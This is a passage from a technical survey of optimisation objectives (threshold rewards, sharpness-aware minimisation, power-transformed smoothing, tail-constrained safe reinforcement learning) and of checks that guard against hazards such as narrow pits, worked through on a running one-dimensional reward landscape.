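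Farhi maximises the probability that the total reward reaches a threshold. Farhi lets the agent observe how much reward it still needs, so that standard algorithms can solve the problem. One application is route planning, where the agent maximises its chance of arriving on time instead of minimising its average travel time.

On the running landscape with a threshold of 1, optimizing this objective leads to a point about 1.1 units from the pit, where 98.7% of draws reach the threshold. The objective counts a slight miss the same as a fall to −44. With a threshold of 0, the flat ground between the hill and the peak would maximize the objective, because every reward there is slightly positive.

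Robey (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, argues that training against the worst perturbation of the data can be too conservative, and proposes robustness to most perturbations instead. This suits a classifier where occasional errors are acceptable. But more than 98% of the draws at the hilltop have positive rewards, so a rule requiring positive rewards on 95% of draws would accept the hilltop despite the pit.

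### Sharpness-aware minimisation

*Sharpness-aware minimisation* (SAM) is the best-known use of worst-case neighbourhoods in machine learning. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020) presents a method for finding weights whose entire neighbourhood has a low training loss. The method is meant to improve performance on new data, and avoiding disasters is at most a side effect.

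An exact worst case would work well on the running landscape. With ρ = 0.2, it selects a point 0.23 units from the pit's centre, where the raw reward is 5.96. This distance does not depend on the pit's depth or its probability under the noise. With ρ = 0.1, it selects the narrow peak instead, because the lowest reward within 0.1 units of the peak is still 6.07. The radius therefore determines which peaks count as narrow, much as σ does for the mean.

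Real algorithms approximate the worst case. *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) describes the usual approximation, which, like Kim and Sim's method, takes one or a few steps in the direction that worsens the result fastest. It then uses the gradient there to update the original weights.

In the running example, this shortcut misses the pit. Suppose the search is 0.5 units from the pit and ρ = 1. The worst reward within ρ is −44, but the steepest way down leads away from the pit to a point 1.5 units from it, where the reward is 4.5. The reward there rises towards the pit, so the algorithm moves the solution that way.

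Li and colleagues object that one or a few steps rarely find the true worst case, and that concentrating on a single bad neighbour overlooks the others. Their tilted version averages the gradients at several perturbed points, giving more weight to those with higher loss. It is easier to optimise than an exact worst case because the bound on how fast its slope can change grows only in proportion to |λ|.

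This average is hard to estimate because most random perturbations lead to an unremarkable loss. Li and colleagues therefore follow each random perturbation with one step towards higher loss, and use only three or five perturbed points per update. They acknowledge that this does not guarantee a correct estimate of the tilted average.

The table shows their results for one network architecture on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The last column gives the largest curvature of the loss at the final weights after training with correct labels.

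| Training | Test accuracy | Test accuracy with 20% of training labels replaced | Largest curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.39% | 61.01% | 342 |
| SAM | 76.52% | 69.00% | 233 |
| SAM, given as much time as the tilted version | 77.40% | 69.20% | not reported |
| Tilted SAM | 77.78% | 69.98% | 141 |

The tilted version clearly found flatter solutions, but its lead in accuracy over SAM on the original labels shrinks from 1.26 to 0.38 percentage points when SAM runs for the same time. Neither accuracy nor curvature would reveal an isolated pit a short distance from the final weights.

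### Magnifying the best value before smoothing

The optimistic side of the family can also help a search find the global optimum. *Global Optimization with A Power-Transformed Objective and Gaussian Smoothing* (Xu, 2024) replaces f with either fᴺ or exp(Nf), then applies Gaussian smoothing with a fixed σ. The exponential version has the same best point as the entropic average with λ = N.

Xu proves that, for any tolerance δ, a large enough N makes the smoothed slope point towards the global optimum in every coordinate where the current point is more than δ away from it. Every local optimum of the smoothed objective then lies within δ of the global optimum in each coordinate, so σ need not shrink during the search.

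The theorem requires f to be continuous on a closed and bounded region and to have a single global maximum. Outside any neighbourhood of the maximum point, f must stay below its maximum value by some margin. The version with powers also requires f to be non-negative. The peak can be arbitrarily narrow.

The running landscape, restricted to −20 to 20, meets the conditions for the exponential version. At σ = 1, an N of about 50 is enough for the slope at the hilltop to lead to the peak 20 units away. But a sample drawn around the hilltop lands on the peak only about once in 10⁸⁶ tries, so an algorithm that estimates the average from samples would stay on the hill, even though the theorem holds for the exact average.

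In Xu's analysis, the required number of updates grows as d²σ⁴/ε², where ε is the target for the squared slope. This bound omits constants that grow exponentially with N. Its dependence on the dimension d is also disputed, since *Probabilistic Smoothing with Ratio-Monotone Transforms for Global Optimization* gives d⁴/ε² for the same method.

Xu's results were encouraging, but the test functions were easier than the landscape with the isolated peak. On the two-dimensional Rosenbrock function, whose maximum of 0 lies on a curved, nearly flat ridge, the exponential method reached −0.18 on average. Standard continuation reached −2.40, and two faster versions of it reached −137 and −88. Particle swarm optimisation, which uses no smoothing, found the exact maximum.

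Xu also used the method to find small changes that make an image classifier give a chosen wrong label. All 100 attacks on handwritten digits succeeded, with changes clearly smaller than those from the other methods. On colour photographs, one of the continuation methods did slightly better.

The 2026 extension allows many other transformations, provided that they preserve the order of rewards and that the ratio between a higher and a lower positive reward grows as the amplification increases. It also allows noise with heavier tails than a Gaussian, which makes distant peaks much easier to find. With Cauchy noise of scale 1, about one in 2,100 draws from the hilltop lands within 0.3 of the peak. In ten dimensions, the other nine coordinates must also be close to the peak's, and the chance falls to about one in eight billion.

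The paper tested the methods on three standard functions in 500 dimensions. The table gives the mean squared distance between the global optimum and the closest point each search reached.

| Method | Ackley | Rosenbrock | Griewank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Gaussian smoothing (ZO-SGD) | 0.28 | 0.06 | 3.62 |
| Xu's exponential method | 5.98 | 0.37 | 3.32 |
| Extension | 0.49 | 0.13 | 1.95 |
| Extension with less noisy gradient estimates | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.23 |

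For each sample, the last version computes a baseline from the other samples and subtracts it from the reward, which makes the gradient estimate less erratic. Without this step, the extension did worse than plain smoothing on two of the three functions. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from better gradient estimates, so the value of the transformation itself is less certain. The paper also finds that Xu's method works only within a narrow range of amplification, because a large N makes the average depend on a few exceptional samples.

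None of these methods distinguishes a good solution from an exploit. They are guaranteed to find the highest value of f, so if an exploit has that value, they find the exploit more reliably than plain smoothing does.

### Tail constraints that no policy met

The cautious averages also have a practical difficulty, because limiting the tail helps only if training can find a solution that is both safe in the tail and useful. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) studied this with simulated robots in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*. In the navigation tasks, a robot had to reach goals, press buttons or push an object while avoiding hazards, and in the locomotion tasks it had to run without exceeding a speed limit.

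Each violation in a time step added to the episode's cost, and the limit was 25 for an episode of up to 1,000 steps. Tetteh and Fleming called a policy tail-safe if its ten highest-cost episodes out of 100 had an average cost of at most 25. They tested the policies without exploration noise, so on the navigation tasks the variation came from the random layouts. Averaging over episodes differs from Gaussian smoothing of a policy's parameters, but the mean can hide bad episodes in the same way.

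They first tested five standard algorithms that limit the expected cost. On three navigation tasks, the worst tenth of episodes cost between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. The mean cost was also over budget in most cases. On the simplest task, the algorithm CPO reduced its mean cost to 19, but its worst episodes still averaged 139, and its reward was only 2.9, compared with about 25 for other algorithms.

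They then tried four kinds of stronger constraint in 38 training runs:

- Feasibility gating predicts whether the robot can still avoid violations. It pursues reward only in situations where the prediction is favourable, and otherwise tries to reduce the predicted violations.
- Budget as state tells the policy how much of the cost budget is left, and replaces the reward with a penalty once the policy has overspent.
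- A tail-driven penalty charges the policy more for costs when the most recent training episodes include very expensive ones.
- A tail prediction for each action estimates the distribution of future costs and penalises actions whose upper tail is high.

All four failed in the same way. As the constraint became stricter, the reward fell towards zero, while the mean cost of the worst tenth stayed above about 130 and often rose. None of the 17 policies that Tetteh and Fleming measured on the simplest navigation task was tail-safe.

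Giving up the task did not make the robots safe. In the worst episodes, violations accumulated over long stretches, as they would if a robot entered a hazard and stayed there, though the experiments do not establish this. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the hazards may lie where the robot has to go, so penalizing danger also penalizes doing the task, but they say their results do not isolate the cause.

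The locomotion tasks were much easier and did not require a special average. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, Tetteh and Fleming's own method achieved a return of about 2,870 with no violations, as did a version that penalised the mean cost instead of the tail. They also obtained some tail-safe policies by lowering the target for the mean, but tried this with only one random seed.

The two groups differed in how often good episodes were also safe. In locomotion, nearly all episodes of the successful policies were both good and safe. On one navigation task, safe episodes earned almost no reward. On another, only 7% of episodes were safe, though some of these earned a high reward.

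Tetteh and Fleming also varied the number of hazards in one navigation task, again with a single seed. With one, four and eight hazards, the return stayed near 27, while the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes was 41, 82 and 177. With two hazards, 94% of episodes were within budget, but the worst tenth still had an average cost of 116. No setting was tail-safe, so the experiment does not show where control becomes possible. At least one method controlled the tail on each locomotion task, but none did on any navigation task, so some other difference between the two kinds of task could be responsible.

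### Keeping the hazard out of the average

A designer can instead leave the smoothed objective unchanged and deal with the hazard separately. On the running landscape, the designer could maximise f_σ while requiring a non-negative raw reward everywhere within 0.2 units of the solution. The best allowed point is 0.22 units from the pit's centre. Its smoothed value is 4.85, compared with 4.87 without the constraint, and its raw reward is 5.96.

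Such a constraint requires the designer to say which outcomes are unacceptable, but not how bad or how probable they are. It also requires a way to find those outcomes. The region of negative reward is 0.041 wide, so 11 tests spaced 0.04 apart would cover the neighbourhood of a candidate. This kind of search becomes impossible when there are many dimensions, unless engineers already know where the hazard is or have a model that predicts it.

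The constraint must also apply to the deployed point itself, because a limit on how often perturbed copies fail can still allow a deployed point in the pit, as the 2% limit did earlier. The navigation experiments also suggest that imposing a constraint does not guarantee that training will find a useful solution that satisfies it.

A limit on the gap between the raw and smoothed values needs no description of the hazard. *Surrogate Gap Minimization Improves Sharpness-Aware Training* (2022) notes that SAM looks for a solution on the surface of the perturbed loss instead of the original one, and such a solution need not be good on both. A designer could therefore maximise f but accept only points where

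|f(x) − f_σ(x)| ≤ η

At σ = 1, the gap is 48.9 in the pit, 9.0 at the narrow peak and about 1.1 on the hill just outside the pit. Limiting the gap to η = 2 rules out the pit and the peak. The best remaining point has a raw reward of 5.998, but it lies only 0.05 units from the pit's centre. If the deployed system has errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, its reward is negative about 20% of the time.

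The raw value is far below the average in a pit and far above it on a narrow peak, so the sign of the gap distinguishes pits from peaks, which smoothing alone cannot do. A designer who wants precise solutions can therefore limit only downward gaps, and one who fears exploits can limit only upward gaps. But exploits and genuine precise solutions both have upward gaps, so the sign doesn't distinguish them.

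The safeguard that needs the least computation is to measure the raw objective at the exact point the designer will deploy. At x = −10, one noiseless evaluation returns −44, while a million noisy draws would only confirm that the average is good. The designer can then try a neighbouring point. As with restarts, comparing the raw values of several saved candidates can also recover a narrow peak.

This check requires no prior knowledge of the hazard, but the evaluation has to trigger it. A single episode will almost certainly miss a failure that depends on a rare situation. The check also can't expose an exploit, because an exploit scores well on the raw objective by definition. To detect one, the designer needs a separate measure of what the system was supposed to do.
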